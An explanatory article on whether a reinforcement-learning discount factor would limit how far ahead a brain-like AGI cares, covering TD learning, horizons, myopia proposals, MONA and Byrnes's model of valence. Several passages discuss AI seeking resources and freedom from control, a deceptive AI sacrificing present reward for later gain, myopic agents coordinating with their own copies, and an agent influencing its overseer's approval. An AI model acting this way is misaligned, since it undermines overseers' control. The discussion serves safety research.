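# Would a brain-like AGI's discount factor set how far ahead it cares?

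## Discount factors, horizons and brain-like AGI

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a program or a robot, can learn to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives an observation of the world and a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. The agent isn't told the right actions, so it has to find out which ones bring reward, including reward that arrives much later. Most such agents have a discount factor, called gamma, that reduces the weight of later rewards. At gamma = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and as gamma approaches 1 rewards far in the future count almost as much as immediate ones.

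The discount factor is naturally read as a measure of how far ahead an agent cares. It is less clear whether that reading would hold for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on the principles of the human brain, and the answer matters for safety. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from control. He traces it to preferences about the distant future, weeks or months away or more, because investments in future options need that long to pay off. If one setting could confine an AGI's concern to the next hour, its programmers would have a simple way to remove that motive.

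### Reward, return and gamma

A reward scores a single moment. What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with each one multiplied by gamma once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t. With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes now, 9 if it comes one step later, and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later.

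One reason for discounting is that an agent that runs forever may collect an infinite total reward whatever it does, which leaves no way to rank its options. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduces discounting to avoid this problem. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that discounting encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. With gamma at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent prefers the shorter route. Murphy also interprets gamma as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so an agent with gamma at 0.99 acts as if each step had a 1% chance of being the last. When the length of the task is fixed and known in advance, designers can set gamma to 1.

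Raising gamma can change an agent's choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50 × gamma − 50 × gamma². Near gamma = 0 the gain hardly counts, and near gamma = 1 the later loss cancels it. The return peaks at 12.5 when gamma is 0.5. The agent therefore goes left when gamma is very small, right when it is intermediate, and left again when it is very large.

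### The critic and temporal-difference learning

An agent cannot see its future rewards, so it has to estimate them. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards, and the learned part of the agent that estimates it is called the critic, or value function. Reward and value can easily differ. For example, a visit to the dentist has low reward but, for most people, high value. Confusing the two is the first practical pitfall that Bista (2026) lists in *Reinforcement Learning*.

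The critic could wait until the end of a task and compare its estimate with what actually came in. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. It moves each estimate towards the estimate made a moment later:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

V(s) is the critic's estimate for state s, and alpha is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The term in brackets is the TD error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the old estimate. A positive error means things are going better than the critic predicted.

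In a simple example, an agent repeatedly walks through a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. Gamma is 0.9, alpha is 0.5, and all estimates start at zero. On the first walk, only the estimate for C changes, rising to 0.5. On the second, the estimate for B rises to 0.225 because the next room, C, now has a positive estimate. The estimate for A first rises on the third walk. After many walks, the estimates settle at 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for A, falling by a tenth with each step back from the reward. Because gamma is part of the learning rule, the critic's estimates are already discounted when the agent uses them.

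In actor-critic learning, a second learned part, the actor, chooses the actions and uses the TD error as feedback. An action followed by a positive error becomes more likely. The actor therefore gets feedback immediately, even if the reward its action leads to is many steps away.

Nothing so far requires the agent to know why room C follows room B. Leike distinguishes two approaches. A model-free agent learns how to act in each situation, either directly or through a value function. A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts what will happen, and plans by simulating courses of action before taking them. Leike notes that model-based methods tend to need less data and more computation.

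### How many steps gamma covers

The weights 1, gamma, gamma² and so on add up to 1/(1 − gamma), which is called the discount horizon. If we read gamma as a probability, as Murphy does, this is also the number of steps an agent can expect to last. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling a type of rocket engine, describes the horizon as a common rule of thumb for how many future steps an agent takes into account, which is roughly 100 at gamma = 0.99.

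Rewards beyond the discount horizon still count, though. At gamma = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and 37% of the total weight lies beyond that point. Leike defines a stricter measure, the number of steps that holds all but a share epsilon of the total weight. The share left after k steps is gamma to the power k, so this number is log(epsilon)/log(gamma), rounded up to a whole step. For gamma = 0.99 and epsilon = 5%, it is about 298 steps, three times the discount horizon. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the same definition and shows that ignoring everything past that point changes the return by at most epsilon, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the return is on the same scale.

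| Gamma | Discount horizon (steps) | Steps holding 95% of the weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 28 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 58 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 298 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 2,994 | 90% |

All of these are measured in steps, and the designer chooses how long a step lasts. In an example of Murphy's, steps of a tenth of a second and a gamma of 0.95 give an expected lifetime of two seconds. The engine paper instead starts from a window of physical time T and a step length Δt, and sets gamma to 1 − Δt/T, so a window of 100 time units with steps of 10 requires a gamma of 0.9. A gamma of 0.99 therefore doesn't determine a horizon in hours or years on its own. It gives a discount horizon of ten seconds for an agent that decides ten times a second, and more than three months for one that decides once a day.

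Multiplying by the same gamma at every step is called geometric discounting, and it is the usual choice. Leike also lists power discounting, where the weight of step t is t raised to a negative power. Under power discounting, the horizon grows as the agent ages. If the weight of step t is 1/t², the horizon that covers 95% of the remaining weight is about 19 times the agent's current age.

### Three things called a horizon

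Many papers call 1/(1 − gamma) the "effective horizon", which invites confusion, because researchers use the word "horizon" for at least three different things.

The discount horizon is a property of the setting alone. Anyone who knows gamma can work it out without ever watching the agent.

How far ahead an agent can plan competently depends on how accurate its world model is, how much computation it can use and how well it has learned. Raising gamma improves none of these, so a chess program with gamma at 1 will still fall for a trap that lies deeper than its search. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* points out that a higher gamma can even make learning harder, because the longer horizon increases the number of actions that compete for credit when a reward arrives.

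"Effective horizon" is the best name for how far ahead an agent cares, meaning the longest delay at which an outcome still changes what the agent chooses. One can test for it, at least in principle, by changing only one outcome at a given delay and seeing whether the choice changes. Someone can care about the distant future without being able to plan for it, as when a parent wants their grandchildren to live well but has no workable plan for bringing that about. It is also possible to forecast the distant future without caring about it, as when an actuary projects a pension fund's payments fifty years out and is indifferent to all of them.

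The discount horizon strongly influences the effective horizon in some artificial agents. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared two kinds of planning agent, one of which places extra value on information. With a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.95, both agents acted myopically on two of the three test problems, and valuing information brought no advantage. With a discount factor of 0.99, the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one of these problems and 22 on the other. However, the problems are small, and the agents have little in common with a brain.

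### What a brain-like AGI would be

Byrnes uses the term "brain-like AGI" for a general AI that works by principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. Nobody has built one. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he describes the brain as running a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning. He excludes large language models because he attributes their abilities overwhelmingly to imitation learning and considers them a profoundly different class of algorithm.

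*Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third post of the series, divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that doesn't. The first, the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are random and useless early in life and improve only through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Evolution gave it fixed, species-specific circuitry, and among other things, it sends reward to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes calls the components of that reward innate drives. In his simplified example, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts in the autumn, so broadly similar learning algorithms produce very different animals.

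The terms of reinforcement learning map onto this picture loosely. Byrnes places the world model and the actor more or less in the cortex, which generates thoughts, including plans, and the critic in the striatum, which estimates how good the current thought is. Innate circuitry in the Steering Subsystem can accept that estimate or replace it with its own, and a thought that is rated poorly gives way to another. The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to what the Learning Subsystem has learned. Debt, grades and soy sauce are all learned concepts, so any account of how a person comes to want to be out of debt has to explain how circuitry with no concept of debt came to reward it.

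In an AGI of this kind, programmers would take over evolution's role. Byrnes expects the source code to have a slot for the reward function, where they could put whatever they liked. *Two subsystems* sorts the possible drives into three groups. The first contains drives that general intelligence may need, such as curiosity. The second contains the remaining human drives, from hunger to the social instincts behind love and guilt. The third contains anything else a programmer might think of, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell. Byrnes expects AGIs to have drives from the third group by default. They would have human social instincts only if researchers worked out how those instincts function and then persuaded developers to include them. If the critic learned by something like the TD rule, gamma would be a number in the same code, and far easier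 to change than the reward function.

This account of the brain is a contested hypothesis. By Byrnes's rough estimate, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins would probably accept most of the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would probably reject it, as would the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. The disagreement matters for motivation because if evolution had wired some concepts into the cortex, innate circuitry might attach reward to them directly, and the explanation of how people come to hold abstract goals would change. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but allows that it could come sooner or take longer.

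There are two rival answers to whether gamma, the discount factor, would set how far ahead a brain-like AGI cares. One is that programmers could lower gamma far enough that outcomes beyond a certain delay would stop affecting what the AGI does. The other is that an AGI could still care about next year even with a low gamma if it judged its plans as thoughts it was having at the time, as people do in Byrnes's picture of the brain.

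## Formal theory: when the discount factor limits an agent's foresight

The case for a limit rests on a short calculation. Suppose no single reward can exceed some maximum, R_max. The most an agent could collect from step T onwards is then R_max at every step forever. After discounting, that comes to

$$\gamma^T R_{\max} + \gamma^{T+1} R_{\max} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^T R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99 and a maximum reward per step (R_max) of 1, all rewards from step 1,000 onward add at most 0.0043 to the return. An agent that maximizes its return would give them all up for a reward of 0.005 now.

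A small change in the discount factor, gamma, can determine whether an agent waits for a larger reward. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 100 after 1,000 steps. If gamma is 0.99, the later reward is worth about 0.004 now, so the agent takes the 1. If gamma is 0.999, the later reward is worth about 37, so the agent waits. The choice switches at a gamma of about 0.9954.

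The calculation depends on the cap on rewards. With gamma at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away still outweighs a reward of 1 now if it is larger than about 23,000. The effective horizon therefore grows with the size of the reward, but slowly. A reward of 100 outweighs 1 now at delays of up to 458 steps, and a reward of a million does so at up to 1,374, so making the reward ten thousand times larger only triples the delay. Compound growth is a more serious problem. If the agent can invest what it has, and the eventual reward grows by more than about 1% per step, growth outpaces discounting at a gamma of 0.99 and the agent always does better by waiting one more step. A firm limit requires capping the reward as well as lowering gamma.

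In any problem with finitely many states and actions, raising gamma above a certain level no longer changes the best policy. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) call this level the "Blackwell discount factor" in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example in which an agent can go left for an immediate reward of 10 or right for a reward of 200 discounted by gamma four times. The two options are equal at a gamma of about 0.47. Above that, the agent always goes right, whether its discount horizon is 2 steps or 1,000.

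### Planning with a world model

A world model lets an agent foresee a reward 1,000 steps away, but it doesn't determine how much the agent values that reward. If the agent plans by simulating the future and multiplies the reward by gamma for every imagined step, the reward of 100 is still worth 0.004.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, demonstrated this with an agent that already knew the exact rules of its environment. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or follow a path that gave 1,000 after six steps. It simulated up to ten steps ahead, far enough to find the large reward. With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.4 or below, it took the 4 every time and collected 792 points over 200 steps. With gamma at 0.6 or above, it followed the path and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered between the two, which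 the researchers attributed to small errors in the simulations when the options were close in value.

They also tried hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + κd, where κ is a constant. With κ at 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 once more and then set out for the reward of 1,000, but it never set out. Although its plans always extended to the large reward, that reward never changed its choices, so its effective horizon was short.

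Geometric discounting produced no such reversals at any gamma, because the agent ranks two future rewards the same way tomorrow as it does today. The agent would also have little reason to raise its own gamma, because the benefits would be distant rewards, which it currently values at almost nothing.

A shallow search limits foresight whatever the value of gamma, and it can make an agent miss many rewards. In a proof in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), an agent passes through a series of junctions and chooses at each between a good path and a decoy. Both paths give no reward for k steps. On the next step, the good path gives the maximum reward and the decoy gives none. The two paths therefore look equal to a planner that searches k steps ahead. If it breaks ties with a rough score for single steps, and the decoy scores higher, it misses every reward in the series. In a 100-step task,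 a planner that looks nine steps ahead would miss nine rewards, even with gamma at 1. A better score for single steps would solve the problem without deeper search.

### Proposals for myopic agents

Some writers on AI safety have proposed deliberately limiting an AI's foresight in this way. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* argues that a deceptive AI gives up utility in the present and near future to gain much more in the far future. If the AI discounted steeply enough, it would value that later gain less than what it gave up.

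The blog post *Open Problems with Myopia* considers the extreme case of an agent that gives later rewards no weight, which amounts to a gamma of 0. In its main example, pressing a button gives an agent +1 in the current episode (one run of a task) and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current reward presses the button. An agent that doesn't press it gives up current reward for the sake of later reward, as a deceptive agent would.

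Discounting is only one way to make an agent short-sighted. *IID vs Myopia*, another blog post, describes an agent's concern for the future as a table of weights, one for each pair of a decision and a reward. Under geometric discounting, the weights fade with delay. Under "episodic myopia", the agent making a decision gives weight to every reward in the same episode and none to rewards outside it. Such an agent could have full foresight up to a fixed date and none after it, which is impossible under geometric discounting with any value of gamma.

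The main objection to these proposals is that long-range reasoning can serve a short-sighted objective. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent which reasons that its earlier and later versions think exactly as it does. If it presses the button, its predecessor presumably pressed it too, so the agent gets +1 from its own press and −10 from its predecessor's. If it refrains, its predecessor presumably refrained too, and the agent gets 0, which leaves it 9 points better off in the current episode.

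An agent can also be unsure what time it is. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every version of the agent that exists after step 1,000. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has already passed, the expected penalty is larger than the 1 point it gains by pressing, so it doesn't press the button.

In both cases, a penalty on a later step changes what the agent does now, so its effective horizon is longer than a gamma of 0 would suggest. Both cases also require unusual reasoning, about copies of oneself or about one's place in time. A commenter on the post expects current training methods to discourage agents from cooperating with their copies if training includes suitable situations.

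*Open Problems with Myopia* also describes an agent whose only goal is not to press the button. This agent refrains too, and it looks patient from the outside. But it would make the same choice if the later penalty were removed, so it isn't refraining because it foresees the penalty.

The distant future can also matter in a more ordinary way, through payment. Suppose someone with long-term aims pays a short-sighted agent today for work on a project that will take ten years to mature. The agent may have to think hard about those ten years to earn its pay, but the project's outcome influences what the agent does only if the payment depends on the payer's prediction of that outcome.

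Setting gamma to 0 removes the weight on later rewards, but it does not determine what the present reward is for. In a comment on *IID vs Myopia*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger warned that an objective about the state of the world "bleeds into full agency too easily". He would prefer an objective that concerns only the agent's output and ignores its effects.

### Where a discount can enter

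A designer can put a discount in several parts of an agent, and lowering it in one part may leave the others unchanged.

- In the critic's training target. TD learning builds gamma into the critic's estimates, so if programmers change it here, the agent's behaviour changes only as the critic relearns.
- In the planning step. The agent multiplies by gamma once for each step it simulates, and a new setting takes effect at the next decision.
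- In the reward function. The reward for an action can include an estimate of its later benefits, and that estimate can have its own discount or none.
- Nowhere. If the agent gives a whole plan a single score, as Byrnes thinks people do, no multiplication by gamma need take place for each step of the plan.

A choice between a reward of 1 now and 100 after 1,000 steps shows why it matters where the discount factor is applied. A critic trained with a gamma of 0.999 values waiting at about 37. If the agent plans with a gamma of 0.5 but simulates only one step before consulting that critic, the value falls to about 18, which is still more than 1. The agent applies the harsher discount only once because the critic covers the other 999 steps.

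A planner that doesn't discount rewards can't fully make up for a critic that discounts them heavily. Suppose the planner simulates ten steps without discounting, then relies on a critic trained with a gamma of 0.9. A reward 30 steps away keeps 12% of its weight, compared with 4% if the discount applied to all 30 steps.

### Rewards that already contain foresight

Reward shaping means adding rewards for progress towards a later goal. Done carelessly, it distracts the agent from the goal. A robot that earns a point for each step towards a door, and loses nothing for stepping away, can earn points forever by pacing back and forth.

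Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in shaping to added rewards of the wrong form. The right form starts from a number for each state, its potential Φ(s), which might reflect the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses it when it returns. Over a whole run, each discounted potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel except the potential of the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect that potential, so the best policy stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except simple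 rescaling can make a worse policy look best.

This theorem doesn't support the idea that shaping can extend an agent's foresight. If the added reward uses the agent's own gamma, the best policy doesn't change, and an agent that would have ignored the distant future still ignores it. The benefit of shaping is faster learning, and the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* cite Wiewiora's (2003) result that a designer can get the same advantages by adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates.

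The situation changes if the added reward comes from a more far-sighted calculation than the agent's own. Suppose a critic has worked out the value V(s) of every state under the best policy, with gamma at 0.9, and the designer uses those values as the potential. The new reward is

$$r' = r + 0.9\,V(s') - V(s)$$

With this reward, an agent with gamma at 0 still considers only its next reward. V(s) is the same for every action available in state s, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent picks the action with the largest r + 0.9V(s′), which is the same action a far-sighted agent with gamma at 0.9 would pick.

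A numerical example is a chain of four states, A, B, C and D. The agent can quit in any state, which ends the run with a reward of 1. In A, B and C it can instead move to the next state for no reward, and in D it can instead collect a reward of 10.

| State | Far-sighted value | New reward for quitting | New reward for carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.29 | −6.29 | 0 |
| B | 8.1 | −7.1 | 0 |
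| C | 9 | −8 | 0 |
| D | 10 | −9 | 0 |

With the original rewards, an agent with a gamma of 0 quits in A, because 1 is more than 0. With the new rewards, it carries on to D and collects the 10 without ever looking more than one step ahead.

The new reward has the same formula as the TD error, which is the actor's feedback in actor-critic learning, so the foresight is in the critic there too. The critic's foresight is still limited, because the values in the table come from a gamma of 0.9, and the one-step agent inherits that discount. The values don't have to be accurate, though. In state A, the agent carries on as long as the critic values B at more than about 1.11, although B's true value is 8.1.

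*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) bases a training method on a similar idea. The agent maximizes only its next reward, which is equivalent to setting gamma to 0. That reward combines the action's immediate result with an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, which the paper describes as "a kind of reward shaping". The overseer may predict consequences but must not wait to see them, because rewarding actual outcomes would let the agent learn strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

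Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, although it does have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. Even with gamma at 0, its effective horizon can be long, because it extends as far as the overseer's foresight. If the overseer comes to expect a different result next year, the approval changes, and the agent's choice may change too. Under this incentive, a consequence that the agent foresees but the overseer doesn't has no effect on the agent's choice.

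Far-sighted behaviour can also appear without being built into the reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models produce coherent paragraphs even though they are trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Their method removes one incentive to plan ahead, but the agent may still do so for other reasons.

### Actions that last for years

The calculations above apply gamma once per tick of a fixed clock, but an agent could instead apply it once per decision. A fifteen-year plan to become a surgeon might involve only ten large decisions, such as which degree to take and where to train. With gamma at 0.9, the final reward keeps 0.9^10, or 35%, of its value. If the same agent discounted once per day, it would multiply by 0.9 about 5,475 times, and less than one part in 10^250 of the value would remain.

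The usual way to represent long actions in reinforcement learning is the options framework, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy for the agent to follow while it lasts, and a rule for when it ends. "Walk to the station" could be an option made up of thousands of small movements. However, an agent in this framework still discounts by elapsed time. When it chooses an option that lasts k steps, it estimates the return as

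$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})$$

Options make planning easier because the agent can compare ten large choices instead of simulating thousands of small ones. They don't change the weight of the final reward, which is multiplied by gamma^k for each option of k steps, just as if the agent had chosen every step separately.

Discounting per decision therefore departs from the standard method, and it has odd consequences. With gamma at 0.9, if the surgeon's fifteen years are split into 100 decisions, the final reward keeps only 0.003% of its value. A thirty-year plan of two decisions also beats a one-week plan of three decisions that leads to the same reward, because the reward keeps 81% of its value under the first plan and 73% under the second. Lowering gamma in such an agent would limit how many decisions ahead it cares about. The limit in years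 would depend on how long its decisions last, and it would grow if the agent learned to plan in larger units.

### Gamma as a guard against model error

A low gamma can also help an agent with a poor world model. Errors in the model add up over a long simulated future, so the agent may do better if it gives less weight to distant predictions.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separated two discount factors that usually go by the same name. The evaluation gamma is part of the problem and determines how well the agent has done. The planning gamma is a setting of the planner, and it can be lower. They proved that the loss from planning with an imperfect model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

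$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

Here γ is the planning gamma and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at that planning gamma, given the rewards.

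The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, and it falls to zero as the planning gamma approaches the evaluation gamma. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. Raising the planning gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this second term by at least a hundred, while collecting more data shrinks it. The best planning gamma therefore tends to be an intermediate value that rises as data accumulate.

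The second term reflects overfitting, where a learner mistakes chance patterns in its data for real ones. When gamma is 0 and no immediate rewards are tied, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. As gamma approaches 1, far more policies can be optimal, depending on the model. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal under some model, so there are many more ways for errors in the model to lead the planner to the wrong policy.

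Jiang and colleagues checked the prediction on 1,000 small random environments of that size, with an evaluation gamma of 0.99. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of experience. With little data, a planning gamma well below 0.99 gave better results, and the best planning gamma rose as the planner received more data.

Later work has extended the result. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, studied agents that face a series of related tasks and carry knowledge from one to the next. These agents start new tasks with more accurate models, so they can plan with a higher gamma. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets each state's planning horizon according to how much model error builds up around it, so an agent can look far ahead in familiar states and only a few steps ahead in others. Lefebvre and Durand present evidence that a shorter horizon can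 help when the agent can't observe everything relevant.

How much reward an agent loses by planning with a low gamma also depends on the environment. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari examined agents with accurate models and identified features of the rewards and of the environment's dynamics that limit this loss. One is how much the agent's actions influence which state comes next. If they have no influence, the agent's current action can't affect later rewards, so it loses nothing by using a gamma of 0.

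An agent that plans with a low gamma because its world model is inaccurate does neglect distant outcomes, but its designers may still judge it by long-run results. If they adjusted gamma to get the best performance, they would tend to raise it as the model improved, so the agent would look further ahead as it became more capable. Developers who kept gamma low for safety would have to give up more and more performance, at least in tasks where distant consequences matter.

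## The architectural argument: plans judged as present thoughts

Byrnes thinks a plan is a thought, and that the human brain rates the whole thought while the person is having it rather than discounting each step. In his account, an outcome next year can affect the rating as easily as one in the next minute, if the thought includes it.

### A predictor that trains on its own output

The basic component of this account is a short-term predictor, a learning circuit that predicts a signal a fraction of a second ahead, say 0.3 seconds. Its inputs, which Byrnes calls the context, can come from almost anywhere in the brain and include the person's current thoughts and plans. When the signal arrives, the circuit adjusts to improve its next prediction.

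Such a circuit can learn to predict much further ahead if its own output serves as the signal it has to predict. In Byrnes's example, the circuit controls the production of digestive enzymes. Innate circuitry in the Steering Subsystem usually sets production to the level the predictor outputs, and that level goes back to the predictor as the correct answer. Sometimes the innate circuitry overrides the predictor based on independent evidence. It raises production if there is food in the mouth and too little enzyme, and stops production if it has been high for a long time and no food has come.

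Let P(c) be the predictor's output in context c, and R the amount that an override demands. The correct answer for the output at step t is then

$$\text{target for } P(c_t) = \begin{cases} R & \text{if an override comes next} \\ P(c_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An override pulls the output just before it towards R. Between overrides, each output moves towards the one that follows it. With enough repetition, the output settles at the value of the next override, however late that override comes, or at its average value if chance is involved.

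Some readers of Byrnes's posts couldn't see why a circuit built to look 0.3 seconds ahead would ever look further. His answer starts with a worm that digs in the seabed for five minutes with the same sensations throughout. An override then shows that the predictor's output was too low, so the predictor raises its output for that context. The next time the worm digs, the output is higher from the first minute, because the predictor is getting the same input as it did at the end.

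Byrnes takes a human example from the psychiatrist David Burns, who as a schoolboy stood terrified at the top of a tall ladder for about 15 minutes until the fear suddenly vanished. On Byrnes's reading, the fear predictor kept confirming its own output and learned nothing until innate circuitry overrode it, and that one override cured Burns of his fear of heights.

One reader objected that an output that repeated exactly every 0.3 seconds would also count as error-free between overrides. Byrnes agreed, but doubted that the circuit would learn to oscillate if its context held steady and its connections changed slowly.

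A harder objection is that the circuit's output seems not to predict the next override. An hour after lunch the enzyme output is low, as it should be, yet the next override will probably raise it for dinner. Byrnes replied that the output affects which override comes next, and that the two reach a balance. In his example, on a scale from 0 to 10, an output of 2 is nearly always too high, and the override is 0 in 90% of cases and 10 in the rest. The average override is 1, so the output drifts down. At 1.7, the override is 0 in 83% of cases and 10 in 17%, which averages 1.7, so the drift stops. He conceded that "prediction" is a slightly odd word for this. After lunch, even a certain dinner has little effect on the output until something in the context, such as the thought of dinner, points to it.

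### Rating a thought

In Byrnes's account, the brain's critic is a circuit of the same kind, but it predicts valence instead of enzymes. His *Valence series 1 Introduction* (2023) defines valence as a property of a thought. A thought with positive valence persists and can lead to action. When the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another.

A thought can combine what the person perceives, what they are doing and what they expect to result. While the critic estimates the thought's valence, many smaller predictors predict bodily reactions such as salivation, goosebumps or a racing heart. The Steering Subsystem uses these predictions, and its own information about hunger, pain and so on, to accept or override the critic's estimate.

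Byrnes gives the example of someone who is downstairs, feels cold and thinks of putting on a cosy sweater. The climb takes 30 seconds and brings no warmth, so the innate circuitry, with no evidence yet that anything good is happening, uses the critic's positive guess, and the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, the warmth triggers an override. Walking upstairs isn't pleasant in itself, as *Valence series 1 Introduction* points out, but it has positive valence because the person is thinking "I'm getting a sweater" and not only "I'm walking up the stairs".

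An activity's valence can therefore change with how a person thinks about it. Going to the gym may appeal to someone who thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, then put them off a moment later when they think of the noise and the smell.

People often compare options by thinking of one after another. Byrnes argues that a thought involves practically the whole cortex, so nobody can fully think "I'll go to the gym" and "I'll go to the café" at once. If the second thought has a lower valence, it fades and the first can return. The same would apply to a film tonight and a holiday next summer. The brain would compare two thoughts that occur moments apart, and the comparison itself wouldn't involve counting the days until the holiday.

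### Next reward or sum of rewards

Byrnes's critic learns by a variant of TD learning. He calls the textbook version "summation" because it adds each reward to the discounted estimate that follows. His own version is a "switch" with no discount factor. When an override comes, it replaces the later estimate, so the critic learns to predict the next reward rather than a discounted sum of all future rewards.

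The choice between a summation critic and a switch critic doesn't always matter. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, received a nonzero reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A summation critic treats every earlier move as having a reward of 0, while a switch critic treats it as having no reward at all. Without discounting, both learn to predict the game's result.

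Summation and switch critics give different values when rewards last. Byrnes observes that a stubbed toe may hurt for 20 seconds or for 40, but he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he couldn't say which it had been. If each second of pain counts as −1, a summation critic with gamma near 1 rates the two injuries at about −20 and −40, while a switch critic rates both at −1. His observation is weak evidence that the brain works like a switch critic because, as he acknowledges, a summation critic can produce the same result with a more complicated reward function. He suspects that the brain is much closer to a switch critic, though it doesn't match either exactly.

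Byrnes argues that a switch critic can support planning, even though it appears to ignore everything after the next reward. In his example, if he eats a tasty jelly bean now, a monster will bite off his arm tomorrow. He wouldn't eat it, because thinking about tomorrow makes the plan seem bad now.

A summation critic could easily get this wrong. With steps of 0.3 seconds, tomorrow is 288,000 steps away. Even if losing the arm is a thousand times as bad as the jelly bean is good, an agent with a summation critic eats the bean unless gamma is above about 0.999976.

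Byrnes's answer doesn't quite fit his own definition, though. The next reward after eating the bean is its sweet taste, which comes a day before the monster, so a critic that predicted only the next event in the world would assign a high value to eating it. The answer works if the thought of the monster can trigger an override by itself. Byrnes allows this, because he holds that innate circuitry responds to thoughts as well as to outside events. For example, someone alone in bed can laugh at a funny thought and enjoy it. Dread at the thought of losing an arm could likewise be the next override, a fraction of a second away. The harm then counts only if the person thinks of it, so someone who didn't know about the monster, or had forgotten it, would eat the bean.

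### Concepts that outlast the delay

As in the corridor of three rooms, TD learning carries value back only one step per attempt. Suppose a person boards a bus to a restaurant and eats there ten minutes later, which is 2,000 steps of 0.3 seconds. If the critic treated each step as a separate state, its value estimate for boarding the bus would first rise on the 2,000th lunch, after about five and a half years of daily lunches. Byrnes estimates that a holiday planned a month ahead is about 10 million steps away, yet people plan such holidays without having taken 10 million of them.

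His explanation is that the critic's inputs include concepts that extend over time. "I'm getting lunch" is active in a person's mind on the bus and still active when they bite into the sandwich. The critic only has to learn that this concept goes with something good, and it can learn that from a single lunch.

In a simple version, the critic keeps one number for each concept and adds up the numbers for the active concepts. The numbers all start at zero, the sandwich is worth 1, and each update closes half the gap between the critic's total and the reward. After the first lunch, the number for "I'm getting lunch" is 0.5. The next day, the thought is worth 0.5 as soon as the person has it, 2,000 steps before the food, without the value having to pass back through the steps in between.

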